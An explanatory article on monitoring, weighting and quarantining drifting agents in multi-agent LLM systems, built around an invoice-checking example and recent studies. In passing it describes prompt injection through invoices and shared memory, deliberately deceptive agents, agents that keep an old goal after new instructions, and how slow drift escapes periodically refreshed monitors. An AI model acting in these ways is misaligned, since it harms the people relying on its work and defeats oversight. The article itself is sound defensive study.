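# Detecting and quarantining agents that drift in multi-agent AI systems

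## What drifting agents are and how a system can respond

A multi-agent AI system is a group of agents, which are programs built on language models, that exchange messages while they work on a shared task such as writing software or handling paperwork. An agent drifts when its behaviour departs from what its designers set it up to do, whatever the cause. It may ignore its role, skip a required step or pursue a different goal, while the agents around it keep treating its messages as reliable. To limit the damage, designers add monitors, which are programs or models that read the agents' behaviour and score how suspicious it is. They also add ways to reduce a suspect agent's influence, such as quarantine, which reversibly restricts the agent's messages, tools or memory access while someone investigates.

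### Agents and how they work together

A language model on its own only produces text. Weber (2026), in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, explains how that text leads to action. The model writes a call to a tool, such as a database query, with the details filled in. The surrounding software holds the passwords and carries out the call. It can then return the result to the model as text, from which the model writes its next step. An agent's role, such as checker or programmer, depends mainly on its standing instructions, and the underlying model is in principle interchangeable. Ten agents with ten roles may therefore run on one model, in which case they form a clone group and tend to make the same mistakes.

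Weber uses "agent" for any component that takes a prompt and returns a response. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, also requires an agent to keep a memory from one turn to the next, carry out plans, and change its surroundings through tools or messages to other agents. Drift matters most for agents in this narrower sense, because a mistake can persist in memory and cause harm through tools.

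A system's topology is the pattern of which agents may send messages to which others. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared four topologies in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. In a centralized system, a lead agent splits up the task, hands the parts to workers and combines their results. In a decentralized system, every agent can message every other, and they reach an answer over several rounds of debate, criticising one another's answers and revising their own. A hybrid system keeps the lead agent but adds some direct contact between workers. Independent agents never exchange messages, and a final step just joins their outputs together. Other systems are peer-to-peer networks with no leader, in which agents divide the work among themselves by votes, auctions or a shared notice board, but Weber reports that centrally controlled designs dominated in 2025.

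In an example accounts office, ten agents check supplier invoices. Each compares an invoice with the purchase order, which is the company's record that it ordered the goods, and sends a lead agent a verdict of approve or hold. Several checkers review each invoice, and the lead agent combines their verdicts. Only the lead agent can release a payment. All eleven agents read from and write to a shared notebook about suppliers. The office has one firm rule, which is that no agent may approve an invoice without a purchase order. One morning, checker 7 starts approving invoices that have no purchase order.

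That is off-protocol behaviour, since it breaks a stated rule of the system. Out-of-character behaviour is a looser notion, meaning that an agent no longer acts as it used to. If checker 7 used to hold one invoice in twenty and now holds one in five hundred, it is acting out of character, though it may have broken no rule. To detect the change, a monitor needs a baseline, which is a description or record of normal behaviour.

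### How one agent's error reaches the others

Errors spread between agents most obviously through messages. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted a plausible but outdated notice, about a data source that had moved, in the instructions of the agent that first received work. They then counted how many agents came to rely on it. In five of the six frameworks they tested, every agent eventually did, including in set-ups where some agents reviewed the others' work. How far an error spread depended a great deal on where it started. In two frameworks with a lead agent, an error planted in the lead agent spread to the whole system, while the same error planted in a worker reached only 16% of the system in one framework and 10% in the other.

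These figures probably overstate the danger of an ordinary error, because a notice in an agent's instructions carries an authority that another agent's remark lacks. When Xie and colleagues instead inserted a bare false claim through ordinary inputs, it ended up in the final product in fewer than 12% of runs for most combinations of framework and task. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, found a similar contrast when they fed factual errors to groups of agents answering questions that require several documents. An error in the input that all agents shared lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, while an error in one agent's input lowered it by about 2 to 4. So a single checker's bad verdict usually does little damage unless it gets into something that all the agents read.

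That happens in shared memory. An agent writes a fact once and others read it many times, so an error in writing it becomes a false premise for every later retrieval, according to *ConsistencyGate* (2026). If checker 7 writes in the notebook that a certain supplier is exempt from purchase orders, the other nine may start approving that supplier's invoices while following their instructions as well as they can. Screening the notebook for suspicious wording would not reliably help. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) studied hostile language rather than false facts, but it showed that a summary of a toxic conversation can pass a classifier as clean and still push later agents towards toxic replies.

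A lead agent offers some protection against faulty workers. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024), which used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both now old models, faulty agents lowered accuracy by 5.5 points in a hierarchy, 10.5 in a flat group, and 23.7 in a chain where each agent hands its work to the next. This is probably because the agent at the top sees several versions of the same answer and can discard the odd one out. Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centralized ones 4.4 times, but those numbers estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures. The multi-agent systems failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent.

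The protection does not cover the lead agent's own mistakes. Workers generally cannot see the whole task, which *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) identifies as a weakness of this design. They are therefore poorly placed to notice when the lead agent has gone wrong.

### Four causes that look alike

Suppose the log shows checker 7 approving a €4,000 invoice with no purchase order. Quite different histories could lie behind that line.

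An agent may drift by mistake. A checker may mistake a delivery note for an order, lose track of a rule in a long conversation, or produce an order number that does not exist. *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Barbi, Yoran and Geva, 2025) studies agents of this kind, using "rogue" to mean confused rather than malicious. Its monitor used the model's uncertainty about its next action to predict whether the group was likely to fail, and restarted the conversation if so. In a detective game, this raised the success rate by 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model and the version of the game.

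Or the checker may have become a little more lenient each week over a long run. Chu describes drift in this narrower sense as having no triggering event, so it can be detected only by comparing hundreds of sessions. How soon it begins is less certain, and the figures in *Agent Drift* (2026) come from a simulation.

A third possibility is compromise by hostile input. In a prompt injection, an attacker takes over the agent with text hidden in a web page, an email, a tool's reply or a document such as a supplier's invoice. Compromise can also look like gradual change. *AgentLAB* (2026) includes attacks made of many inputs, each harmless by itself, that together shift an agent's goal. An attacker can also plant an instruction in long-term memory during one session for the agent to act on in another. Chu observes that no single session then contains evidence of both the planting and the action.

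Finally, an agent may deceive deliberately, pursuing some other goal and hiding that it is doing so. *AI Deception* (2025) distinguishes this from a plain falsehood by whether the behaviour is strategic, and uneven performance alone does not show that. Outside observers have little evidence to judge by. People can infer what an animal believes from what it does because they already know roughly what it wants, but *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that a language model's beliefs and goals are both uncertain. The reasoning that many models write out before acting helps predict what they will do, but *Trilemma* (2026) found it too changeable to settle, in many cases, whether an agent did something intentionally.

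A remedy for one cause of drift may be useless against another. A restart often fixes a confused agent, but a compromised one will read the same invoice or notebook entry afterwards and go wrong again, so somebody has to find the hostile text, delete it and check every other agent that read it. If an agent has changed gradually, a restart clears what has built up in the conversation, but the change may return if the surroundings that produced it stay the same. If the agent is deceptive, a fresh copy of the same model may have the same goal, and the agent's explanation of its own conduct is weak evidence. OWASP (2025), an organisation that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, accordingly has separate entries for poisoned memory, forged messages between agents, cascading failures and rogue agents.

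The fault may also lie outside the agent. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) traces faults that begin in the software that queues, orders and matches messages. If that software attached checker 7's approval of one invoice to the next invoice in the queue, taking the checker out of service would not fix the problem.

When the cause of an agent's behavior is unclear, one option is to assume an ordinary error. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of reported incidents, used a classifier instructed to do this, because a coding agent that deletes files without being asked may have a conflicting objective or may just have misunderstood. This rule is fair for assigning blame but a poor guide to containment, because the harm, such as the loss of €4,000, is the same whatever the cause.

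### Responses in order of severity

In the mildest response, the monitor examines the suspect agent's work more closely, or a person samples it, and the agent keeps all its influence. The next step is to lower the agent's weight, which is how much its answer counts when the lead agent or a vote combines the group's answers. The agent keeps working, so the system can keep gathering evidence about it.

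Quarantine cuts off some or all of an agent's messages, tools and memory access. In a system of ten invoice checkers, for example, the other nine take over the quarantined agent's invoices, and it returns if the examination clears it. Removal takes the agent out with no planned return. If the agents vote on removal, the result is trustworthy only while the faulty voters are a small enough minority.

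None of these steps repairs what has already happened. Citing earlier work, *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) notes that resetting an agent's message history does not undo anything it has written elsewhere. Barbi and colleagues ran into the same limit. They could restart the whole detective game, where agents had only exchanged information, but in a fishing game, where agents had already taken fish from a common stock, they could only rerun the last discussion. Restarting agents would not reverse a sent payment either, so the severity of a response should depend on what the agent is about to do as well as on how suspect it looks.

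In one sense, weighting comes first, because it acts while the lead agent is still combining verdicts, before any payment is made. Suppose three checkers review an invoice without a purchase order. Checker 7 approves it, another checker approves it because of the false entry in the notebook, and the third votes to hold it. The lead agent pays if approvals carry at least two thirds of the total weight. If each checker has a weight of 1, approvals carry exactly two thirds and the lead agent pays. If checker 7's weight has already fallen to 0.25, approvals carry 1.25 out of 2.25, or 56%, and the lead agent holds the invoice.

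Weighting also comes first because it doesn't require anyone to reach a conclusion about the agent. To quarantine checker 7, somebody must decide that the evidence is strong enough. An agent's weight usually follows its reputation, a score computed from its past conduct. The weight can drop slightly after one odd approval and recover after a week of good ones, without anyone determining whether the cause was confusion or an attack. If the suspicion was wrong, the checker has lost some influence for a few days.

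Weighting only affects outputs that the system combines. It would not stop a checker that could send payments itself. It also does not remove checker 7's note from the notebook or limit the lead agent, whose decision is not combined with any other. Those cases require restricting access to tools and memory.

### Counting right and wrong flags

Any system that responds to drift will sometimes flag, quarantine or remove an agent that is behaving as intended, which is a false positive. Suppose the ten checkers work for 100 days, or 1,000 checker-days, and checker 7 drifts on the last 20 days. For each checker-day, a monitor judges whether the checker is drifting, yes or no. The counts below are invented.

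| | Drifting | Behaving as intended | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The true positive rate is the share of drifting checker-days that the monitor flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of blameless checker-days that it flags, 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 16 of 65, or about 25%. The base rate is the share of all checker-days with drift, 20 of 1,000, or 2%. Because blameless checker-days greatly outnumber drifting ones, a monitor can have a low false positive rate and still be wrong in about three of every four flags.

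Errors spread from agent to agent, which makes false positives even more likely. Yu and colleagues disabled one agent in a group and tested methods of finding it. Comparing each agent's behaviour with its normal behaviour located the faulty agent in 43% of cases, with a false positive rate of 23%. A method that also estimated how much of each agent's change came from the agents that supplied its input raised the success rate to 77% and cut the false positive rate to 5%. They call the finding exploratory, but the same difficulty arises in the accounts office, where a monitor that looks only for changed behaviour will flag every checker that accepted the note.

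## How agents drift and how to set a baseline

Agents can drift without being attacked. *Agent Drift*, a paper from January 2026, divides this kind of drift into three types. In semantic drift, an agent's output moves away from the original intent while still looking like valid work, as when a financial analysis agent gradually shifts from describing risks to describing opportunities. In behavioural drift, an agent adopts a new strategy, such as the paper's example of a compliance agent that starts storing intermediate results in its chat history instead of its memory tool. In coordination drift, the agents work together less well, perhaps because a routing agent has started to favour some workers and leave others idle. Because coordination drift is a problem with how the group works together, removing any one agent may not fix it.

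### The Agent Stability Index

The paper combines twelve measures into an Agent Stability Index. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect stability.

| Group | Weight | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Similarity of answers to equivalent inputs; similarity of reasoning steps; match between confidence and accuracy |
| Tool use | 0.25 | Choice of tools; order of tool calls; values passed to each tool |
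| Coordination | 0.25 | How often agents agree; messages needed to hand over a task; how far each agent keeps to its own kind of task |
| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | Variation in answer length; new kinds of error; how often a human has to step in |

The index averages the three measures in each group, multiplies each average by the group's weight and adds the results. The first 20 interactions serve as the baseline. The index then covers windows of 50 interactions and signals drift when it falls below 0.75 in three consecutive windows.

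An average like this can hide a serious breach. If checker 7 stopped searching for purchase orders, its tool use would change sharply. But even if all three tool measures fell to 0 while the other nine stayed at 1, the index would be exactly 0.75 and would not signal drift. The index is better at detecting a general decline than one missing step.

The paper's figures all come from Abhishek Rath's simulation of 847 workflows, not from deployed systems. The index fell below 0.85 after a median of 73 interactions, and drifting systems completed 50.6% of their tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable ones. The methods section describes simulated workflows and simulated time, although the limitations section mentions financial services data and 18-month observation windows, which might suggest a field study. The numbers follow from the simulation's assumptions and are not evidence of how often working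 agents drift.

### Goal drift

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested real models in an artificial stock market. Each agent managed a fund with one assigned goal, such as cutting the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The researchers compared each test run with a baseline run, in which the same agent had the same goal and no pressure to depart from it. If an agent put 80% of its budget into stocks that fitted its goal in the baseline run and 60% in the test run, its drift score was 0.2.

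In one version of the test, which applied no outside pressure, the instructions told the agent to pursue profit for a while and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of profit-seeking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to its goal almost perfectly even after 64. Agents usually drifted more by failing to sell the wrong stocks than by buying them. A monitor in the accounts office would likewise have to notice when checker 7 fails to make a search.

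Researchers disagree about what causes drift. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites Li and colleagues (2024), who found that models began to depart from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. They suspected that the growing conversation outweighs the instructions at its start. Arike and colleagues tested a similar idea by replacing the profit-seeking phase with meaningless filler of the same length, and nearly all the drift scores fell substantially. Length alone therefore explains little of the goal drift they saw. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, drift grew with the number of strings, which suggests that agents copy the pattern of their own past replies. They consider this result only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. If they are right, a checker that has approved hundreds of sound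 invoices in a row may approve the next one because it approved the others.

Newer models resist drift better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the same market with models from 2025 and added messages urging the agents to abandon their goal. These models hardly drifted over 30 steps. But when they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 steps, and could see its whole history, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. Most models recovered in a simulated emergency room, which offered fewer possible actions. So replacing checker 7 with a better model may not help if the new checker inherits the old one's conversation.

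### Drift in roles and manner

An agent can also abandon its role and mirror its partner. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025), in *Echoing*, studied more than 2,500 conversations between agents and found that this happened in up to 70% of conversations, depending on the model and the subject, and in 32.8% for advanced reasoning models. It appeared as conversations reached seven or more turns. Requiring structured responses reduced the rate to 9%. A checker that negotiates at length with a supplier's agent might likewise end up arguing the supplier's case. Asking agents to challenge one another may not prevent this, since *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a study in which instructions to debate made agents' personas less stable.

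Drift also depends on the subject of the conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) used measurements from inside three open models to track how close each stayed to its default character as a helpful assistant. The models stayed close in conversations about coding and writing, but moved away when users talked about emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. How close a model was depended mostly on the latest user message and much less on how close it had been a turn earlier. Some of what looks like slow drift may therefore be a response to different messages. This kind of drift is probably rare in invoice checking, which resembles coding more than therapy.

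The best evidence from real work comes from *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which collected 57 long sessions, mostly of programming, between people and coding agents. The researchers copied a session at several points and asked each copy an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was. The baseline was the same model with meaningless filler of the same length in place of the session. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 3 for how well they kept to an assistant's usual cautious manner. On one long session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 lower than their baseline.

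Across the 57 sessions, the shift was already present at the earliest point measured and shrank slightly afterwards. *Drift No More?* (2025) similarly found that drift levelled off, and that reminding the model of its goal reduced it. Both results contradict the simulation in *Agent Drift*, where the decline was more than twice as fast in the fourth hundred interactions as in the first.

The size of the shift in real sessions is uncertain, however. Its average across all 57 was only 0.165 points, and when Ding and colleagues repeated the scoring with five different models as judges, the results differed even on the direction of the shift. A stated preference for Python also doesn't mean that an agent is failing at its job. Agents made more accurate tool calls with the real session in context than with an unrelated one, which the researchers attributed to useful details in the real session.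 But in chat without tools, some models began to break simple instructions about output format.

### Debates that wander from the question

A group can drift even if no member has obviously changed. In *Stay Focused*, Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025) had three agents debate problems from ten datasets for seven turns. All three ran on Llama 3.1 70B, each with a different expert persona, and they voted on an answer after every turn. The researchers scored each answer against the correct one and subtracted the previous turn's score, so a negative number meant the answer had got worse.

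Between 6.6% and 15.5% of debates on reasoning and knowledge questions drifted at some point, depending on the dataset. The figure was 20.8% for an instruction-following test and between 74.6% and 88.6% for summarising, paraphrasing and translating. Those last rates probably overstate the problem, because these tasks are scored by similarity to a reference text, and a harmless change of wording can lower the score. The share of drifting debates that returned to their earlier score ranged from 8.5% in translation to 45.4% on ethical questions.

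Continuing to debate did slightly more harm than good. Across the six reasoning and knowledge datasets, 411 of 5,486 debates got worse and 286 improved, while the rest ended about where they began. Eight people then read 170 excerpts from drifting debates. The most common problem they found was a lack of progress, which appeared in 60 excerpts. Agents that had converged on an answer kept proposing small changes, some of which made it worse. The readers saw no drift in 29 excerpts.

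The agents in these debates saw only the previous turn and the last agreed answer, which may have made them more likely to lose track of the discussion. The scores measure the group's answer and do not identify the agent responsible. In one example, an agent playing an English instructor made a logical error and the other two agreed with it.

### A written protocol

The simplest baseline for detecting drift is a written protocol that specifies which messages an agent may send, which tools it may use and the order of its steps.

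*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) uses one for agents that repair software. The agent must find the fault, write a fix and test it. If the agent tries to submit an untested fix, the system blocks the action. If the agent spends a long time searching the code, the system lets it continue but adds advice, because a hard fault may need a long search. The accounts office could also distinguish forbidden behaviour from behaviour that is only unusual.

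A checker's protocol can be a state machine, which lists the states an invoice can be in and the actions the checker may take in each.

| State of the invoice | What the checker may do | State that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Received | Read the invoice | Read |
| Read | Search the order database | Order found, or No order |
| No order | Send "hold" | Closed |
| Order found | Compare the invoice with the order | Match, Small difference (5% or less), or Large difference |
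| Match | Send "approve" | Closed |
| Small difference | Send "approve" or "hold" | Closed |
| Large difference | Send "hold" | Closed |

Suppose checker 7 reads the €4,000 invoice and immediately sends "approve". The invoice is still in the state Read, where the only permitted action is a search, so the monitor can flag the approval without knowing whether an order exists. If the checker searches, finds no order and approves anyway, the monitor can flag that too, because "approve" is not permitted in the state No order.

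An invoice moves to Order found based on the database's reply, not the checker's account of that reply, so the checker can't advance an invoice by making up an order number. Reading the shared notebook never changes an invoice's state, so a false note that a supplier is exempt from purchase orders can't get an invoice approved.

A protocol of this kind produces few false positives if it is complete, but the people who write it will leave things out. If they forget credit notes, for example, the monitor will flag every checker that handles one sensibly. The monitor also can't detect bad judgement within the rules. In the state Small difference, the checker may choose to approve or hold, so a checker that approves everything there breaks no rule.

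### The agent's own record

An agent's earlier record can reveal drift. Suppose that in March, checker 7 held 30 of every 100 invoices that came in slightly above the order, and that by September it holds 2, although it still searches for every order and compares every amount. If the average order is €4,000 and the average difference is 4%, each extra approval costs €160. The 28 extra approvals cost €4,480, which is more than the cost of paying a single €4,000 invoice that has no order.

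Suppose also that all ten checkers have changed in the same way because each read a note in the shared notebook that suppliers are charging more for freight this year. Checking them against the protocol turns up no breach, and no checker stands out from the others. The change shows up only in a comparison with the record from March, and that comparison can't establish whether the change is wrong. If freight prices really have risen, all ten flags are false positives.

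A record can consist of ordinary work or of answers to set questions. *SPASM* (2026) takes the second approach. It asks an agent playing a character the same questions about its concerns, emotions and motives throughout a conversation, turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures how far the answer at turn *t* lies from the first:

drift at turn *t* = cosine distance(answer at turn *t*, first answer)

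Cosine distance is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. Because the questions stay the same, a change in the workload cannot by itself change the score, as it could if the score came from a record of ordinary work. If a model's behaviour depends mostly on the latest message, as Lu and colleagues found, such a record partly reflects what other people happened to send.

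A short record is also unreliable. A checker that holds one invoice in twenty has a 36% chance of holding none of its first twenty. If that happened during the 20-interaction baseline used in *Agent Drift*, the checker's normal holds would later look like new behaviour. If the agent had already drifted when recording began, the record would make the fault look normal. The early shift that Ding and colleagues observed suggests this can happen, which is a reason to use their method of comparing the agent with a version of the same model that has not been through the session.

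The greatest weakness of using an agent's own record as the baseline is that a legitimate change of task looks like drift. In another experiment, Menon and colleagues rewrote the agent's instructions partway through, changing its goal from profit to cutting emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. A monitor that relied on each agent's own record would have flagged the GPT and Gemini models for following their new instructions and missed the two models that ignored them.

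### Peers doing the same task

A third baseline is the behaviour of other agents doing the same work at the same time. It needs no history, so it can cover a new agent from its first day, and it works well when a change affects all the agents. If the company starts accepting small freight charges, all ten checkers will hold fewer invoices and none will stand out.

The comparison is fair only if the checkers do the same work. A checker that receives every invoice from one disorganised supplier will hold more invoices than its peers for good reason. The office can avoid this by assigning invoices at random, or by comparing checkers only on invoices that several of them review.

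Even then, peer comparison flags an agent that is right when the others are wrong. Suppose nine checkers rely on the false note about the exempt supplier and approve its invoices. Checker 3 searches the database, finds no order and holds them. The monitor flags checker 3 because it differs from the other nine. Comparison with the protocol would clear checker 3 and flag the others. When the two methods disagree about a stated rule, the monitor should follow the protocol.

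The index in *Agent Drift* has the same weakness, because it counts unanimous or large-majority decisions as a sign of stability. If nine of the ten checkers wrongly approved the invoices, their agreement would raise the group's score. If checker 3 then persuaded four of them to hold the invoices too, the even split would lower it. The danger is greatest in a clone group, whose members tend to make the same mistakes, and in long conversations, where an agent that echoes its partner removes the disagreement that would have revealed a problem. Wrong majorities do more harm when agents can vote to remove one another.

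### When to refresh a baseline

A baseline goes out of date when the work changes for a good reason. If the company decides that freight charges of up to 5% are acceptable, the share of small differences that checkers hold may fall from 30% to 2% overnight. The old baseline will then flag all ten checkers every day until somebody replaces it. The office should refresh the baseline after a known change, such as a new rule, a new tool or a new kind of invoice.

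Operators also need a new record when they change models, because a record made with one model predicts another's behavior poorly. When Ding and colleagues extended their tests in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points on their 3-point scale, while GPT-6 hardly shifted.

Refreshing the baseline on a fixed schedule is riskier because it can absorb slow drift into what counts as normal. Suppose checker 7 at first holds 30% of invoices with small differences, and the rate falls by one percentage point a week. The monitor raises an alarm when the rate is more than 5 points from the baseline, and there are enough invoices that chance has little effect. With the original baseline, the monitor raises an alarm in week 6, when the rate reaches 24%. But if the office resets the baseline to the current rate every four weeks, the gap never exceeds 4 points. After 28 weeks, the checker holds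 only 2% of these invoices, and the monitor has raised no alarm.

If the monitor tolerates a gap of *d* and the office refreshes its record every *T* weeks, steady drift at *d*/*T* or slower goes unnoticed. With a tolerance of 5 points and a refresh every four weeks, an agent can drift by up to 1.25 points a week without being noticed. Refreshing every 26 weeks lowers that limit to about 0.2 points a week, but leaves the office with an outdated record for longer after a legitimate change. None of the studies above compared refresh schedules, so the office has to choose one using this arithmetic and how often the work changes.

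The office can reduce the risk by keeping the original record and comparing each new one with both it and the last. A person should approve every refresh and leave out any days on which an agent was under suspicion. The office can also keep a fixed set of old invoices whose correct verdicts people have already worked out. Every month, it can run these through a copy of each checker, so that the test doesn't disturb the live work. Ding and colleagues questioned copies of their coding sessions in a similar way. If a checker's verdicts on the old invoices have changed but the rules have not, new kinds of invoice can't be the cause.

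## Monitoring one agent at a time

Monitors that watch a single agent differ mainly in the data they read. While checker 7 handles an invoice, its model turns the text into long lists of numbers, calculates a probability for each possible next word, writes messages and calls tools. A monitor can read data from any of these stages.

| What the monitor reads | What it computes | What it produces | Cost | Access it needs |
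|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | How uncertain the model was when it chose an action | An estimated chance that the task will succeed | Almost nothing, since the model has already calculated the probabilities | Probabilities of the likeliest tokens |
| Sequence of actions | Whether steps are missing, repeated or stalled, by fixed rules | The name of the broken rule | A few milliseconds | A log of actions |
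| Message text | A second model's answer to a question about the text | A verdict with a reason | An extra model call for each check | The messages |
| Internal activations | Distance from normal activations, or position along a chosen direction | A number | Under 1% of the model's running time | The model's weights |

### Token probabilities

Before writing each token (a word or piece of a word), a language model calculates a probability for every possible token. Barbi and colleagues built their monitor from three statistics of these probabilities. The surprise of a token with probability *p* is −log *p*, which is larger for less likely tokens.

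- Entropy is the average surprise: *H* = −Σ *p* log *p*
- Varentropy is the variance of the surprise: *V* = Σ *p* (−log *p* − *H*)²
- Kurtosis is high when most of that variance comes from rare, very surprising tokens: *K* = Σ *p* (−log *p* − *H*)⁴ / *V*²

Suppose checker 7 is about to write its verdict and only two tokens are possible. With natural logarithms, the statistics are as follows.

| Probabilities of "approve" and "hold" | Entropy | Varentropy | Kurtosis |
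|---|---|---|---|
| 98% and 2% | 0.10 | 0.30 | 48 |
| 55% and 45% | 0.69 | 0.01 | 1.04 |

A checker that is nearly tossing a coin therefore has high entropy and low values of the other two.

Barbi and colleagues tested the monitor mainly on a detective game for two agents. One agent had a description of the culprit and the other had descriptions of ten suspects, so they had to exchange information before making an accusation. The monitor read the probabilities wherever an agent wrote a suspect's number and kept the highest value of each statistic. It used only the ten most likely tokens, so it can work on a closed model if the provider supplies those tokens' probabilities.

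The researchers then trained a classifier on 210 games to estimate a game's chance of success from the turn number and one or more of the statistics. They used another 90 games to choose the best combination of statistics and the threshold for an alarm. For Qwen-2.5-72B, the best monitors used only the turn number and one statistic, which was varentropy for the agent making the accusation and entropy for its partner. If the estimated chance of success fell below the threshold, the system restarted the game.

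| Qwen-2.5-72B in the detective game | Success rate | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 59.8% | 23.9 |
| One reset, triggered at random | 62.5% | 34.3 |
| One reset, triggered by the monitor | 70.1% | 31.7 |
| Two resets, triggered by the monitor | 72.2% | 42.5 |
| Reset of the flagged agent's step only | 56.6% | 20.1 |

The success rates are averages over four runs of 180 games, with standard errors of less than 2 points. Resetting at random raised the success rate by 2.7 points, because a second attempt is another chance to succeed. The monitor raised it by 10.3 points, so most of its benefit came from choosing when to reset.

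Resetting only the flagged agent did not help, though the drop of 3.2 points is small enough to be chance. The reset probably failed because whatever had confused the agent was still in the conversation. If checker 7 triggers an alarm, the fault could likewise lie in the messages it received.

To find out what set off the alarms, Barbi and colleagues reviewed 50 from games played by a different model, Llama-3.1-70B. In 48% of cases an agent had shared false information, in 16% it kept asking about the same suspect, in 8% it had lost track of its role, and in 4% it had forgotten something its partner told it. The researchers found no fault in the remaining 24%, so about a quarter of the alarms may have been false. The false positive rate can't be calculated from this sample, because that would require a count of all the turns on which agents behaved properly. The monitor also missed some failures,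 since 20% of games failed without an alarm.

The results from the fishing game, GovSim, are much less certain. The agents had to keep a shared stock of fish above a minimum for 12 rounds. With Qwen-1.5-110B, the monitor raised the share of games in which the stock survived from 35% to 55%. But there were only 20 games, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap, at about 15% to 55% without the monitor and 33% to 77% with it. With GPT-4o the stock always survived, and the monitor raised efficiency, a measure of how fully the agents used the available fish, from 69.1% (plus or minus 6.6 points) to 76.0% (plus or minus 4.8). Those intervals overlap too. The models in both games all date from 2024, and uncertainty may not predict failure as well in newer ones.

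Training such a monitor requires examples of both success and failure. Barbi and colleagues could not train one for weaker models in the fishing game, because those models almost never succeeded. The method is also designed to detect confusion by measuring uncertainty, so it may miss bad decisions made confidently. A checker that has read a false note exempting a supplier may approve that supplier's invoices without showing any uncertainty, and so may a deceptive checker.

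### The sequence of actions

A log of actions can reveal a skipped step no matter how confident the agent was. LivePlan, the monitor for programming agents that Liu and colleagues published in August 2026, relies on such a log. LivePlan adds each action to two records after the agent proposes it and before the software carries it out.

One record is a graph in which each distinct action is a point and arrows show the order of the steps. If the agent repeats an earlier action, an arrow points back to it, and several such arrows can form a loop. The other record is the sequence of phases, from searching the code to testing a fix. LivePlan checks for missing phases and counts more than seven consecutive steps in one phase as stalling. Liu and colleagues chose seven because the longest stretch in one phase averaged 5.6 steps in successful runs and 7.6 in failed ones. These averages are close,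 so the rule probably flags many runs that are going well.

LivePlan blocks loops and skipped phases, up to five times in a row, but responds to stalling or a single repeated action with advice only. Fixed rules decide when to ask for advice, and a second, stronger model writes it. To measure each part's contribution, Liu and colleagues also tested the rules with standard, prewritten advice, and the advisor model without the rules, which checked the agent every five steps. The table gives the share of Python repair problems solved in SWE-bench Pro, a set of real software faults.

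| Agent's model | Agent alone | Rules with standard advice | Advisor every five steps | Rules with advisor (LivePlan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8% | 25.0% | 28.8% | 34.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2% | 18.9% | 26.1% | 28.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5% | 54.2% | 54.5% | 58.0% |

The rules took a few milliseconds to run, and the advisor cost between 1 and 6 cents per problem. Some of the improvement may be luck, because the same agent can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. When Liu and colleagues counted only problems on which the unaided agent got the same result twice, LivePlan's gains shrank to between 3.4 and 9.9 points, but it still outperformed the alternatives.

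The study gives no false positive rate, but LivePlan raised an alarm and called the advisor in 83% to 94% of runs on these problems. With MiniMax-M2.5, it did so on 83% of the problems, although the agent had solved 52.5% of them when working alone. So on at least a third of all the problems, the rules raised an alarm even though the agent had solved the problem without help.

These alarms did little harm because they usually led only to advice. With LivePlan, the three agents failed on 2, 2 and 7 of the problems they had solved alone, compared with 16, 11 and 17 with the advisor that checked every five steps. The same rules would do far more harm if every alarm led to quarantine. In the accounts office, an alarm could remind a checker to search for the purchase order, but most alarms would be a poor reason to take the checker out of service.

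### A second model as judge

A model judge reads an agent's messages and answers a question about them in words. *The Cognitive Companion* (Khan and Khan, 2026) describes a simple one for agents working through reasoning tasks. Every two steps, the judge read the agent's last three steps and classified the agent as on track, looping, drifting or stuck. It also gave a one-sentence reason and, if necessary, guidance that the system added to the agent's instructions. The judge and the agent were both Gemma 4 E4B, a small model, and the judge increased computation by about 11%.

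On tasks where agents tended to loop, the judge reduced repetition by 52% to 62%. On more structured tasks, such as decisions about databases, monitoring didn't help or made the results worse. The main comparison covered only six tasks with three runs of each, so these results are preliminary. Still, invoice checking is a structured task, and an office should test whether a judge's interruptions do more harm than good.

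Liu and colleagues argue against using models as judges at all. They say a model that has to both diagnose a problem and recommend a remedy tends to find a problem even when there is none. In one of their examples, an advisor reviewed a successful run without knowing that it had succeeded, and wrote a new plan that told the agent to change a file that did not exist. The agent spent its first ten steps looking for the file and finished without a fix.

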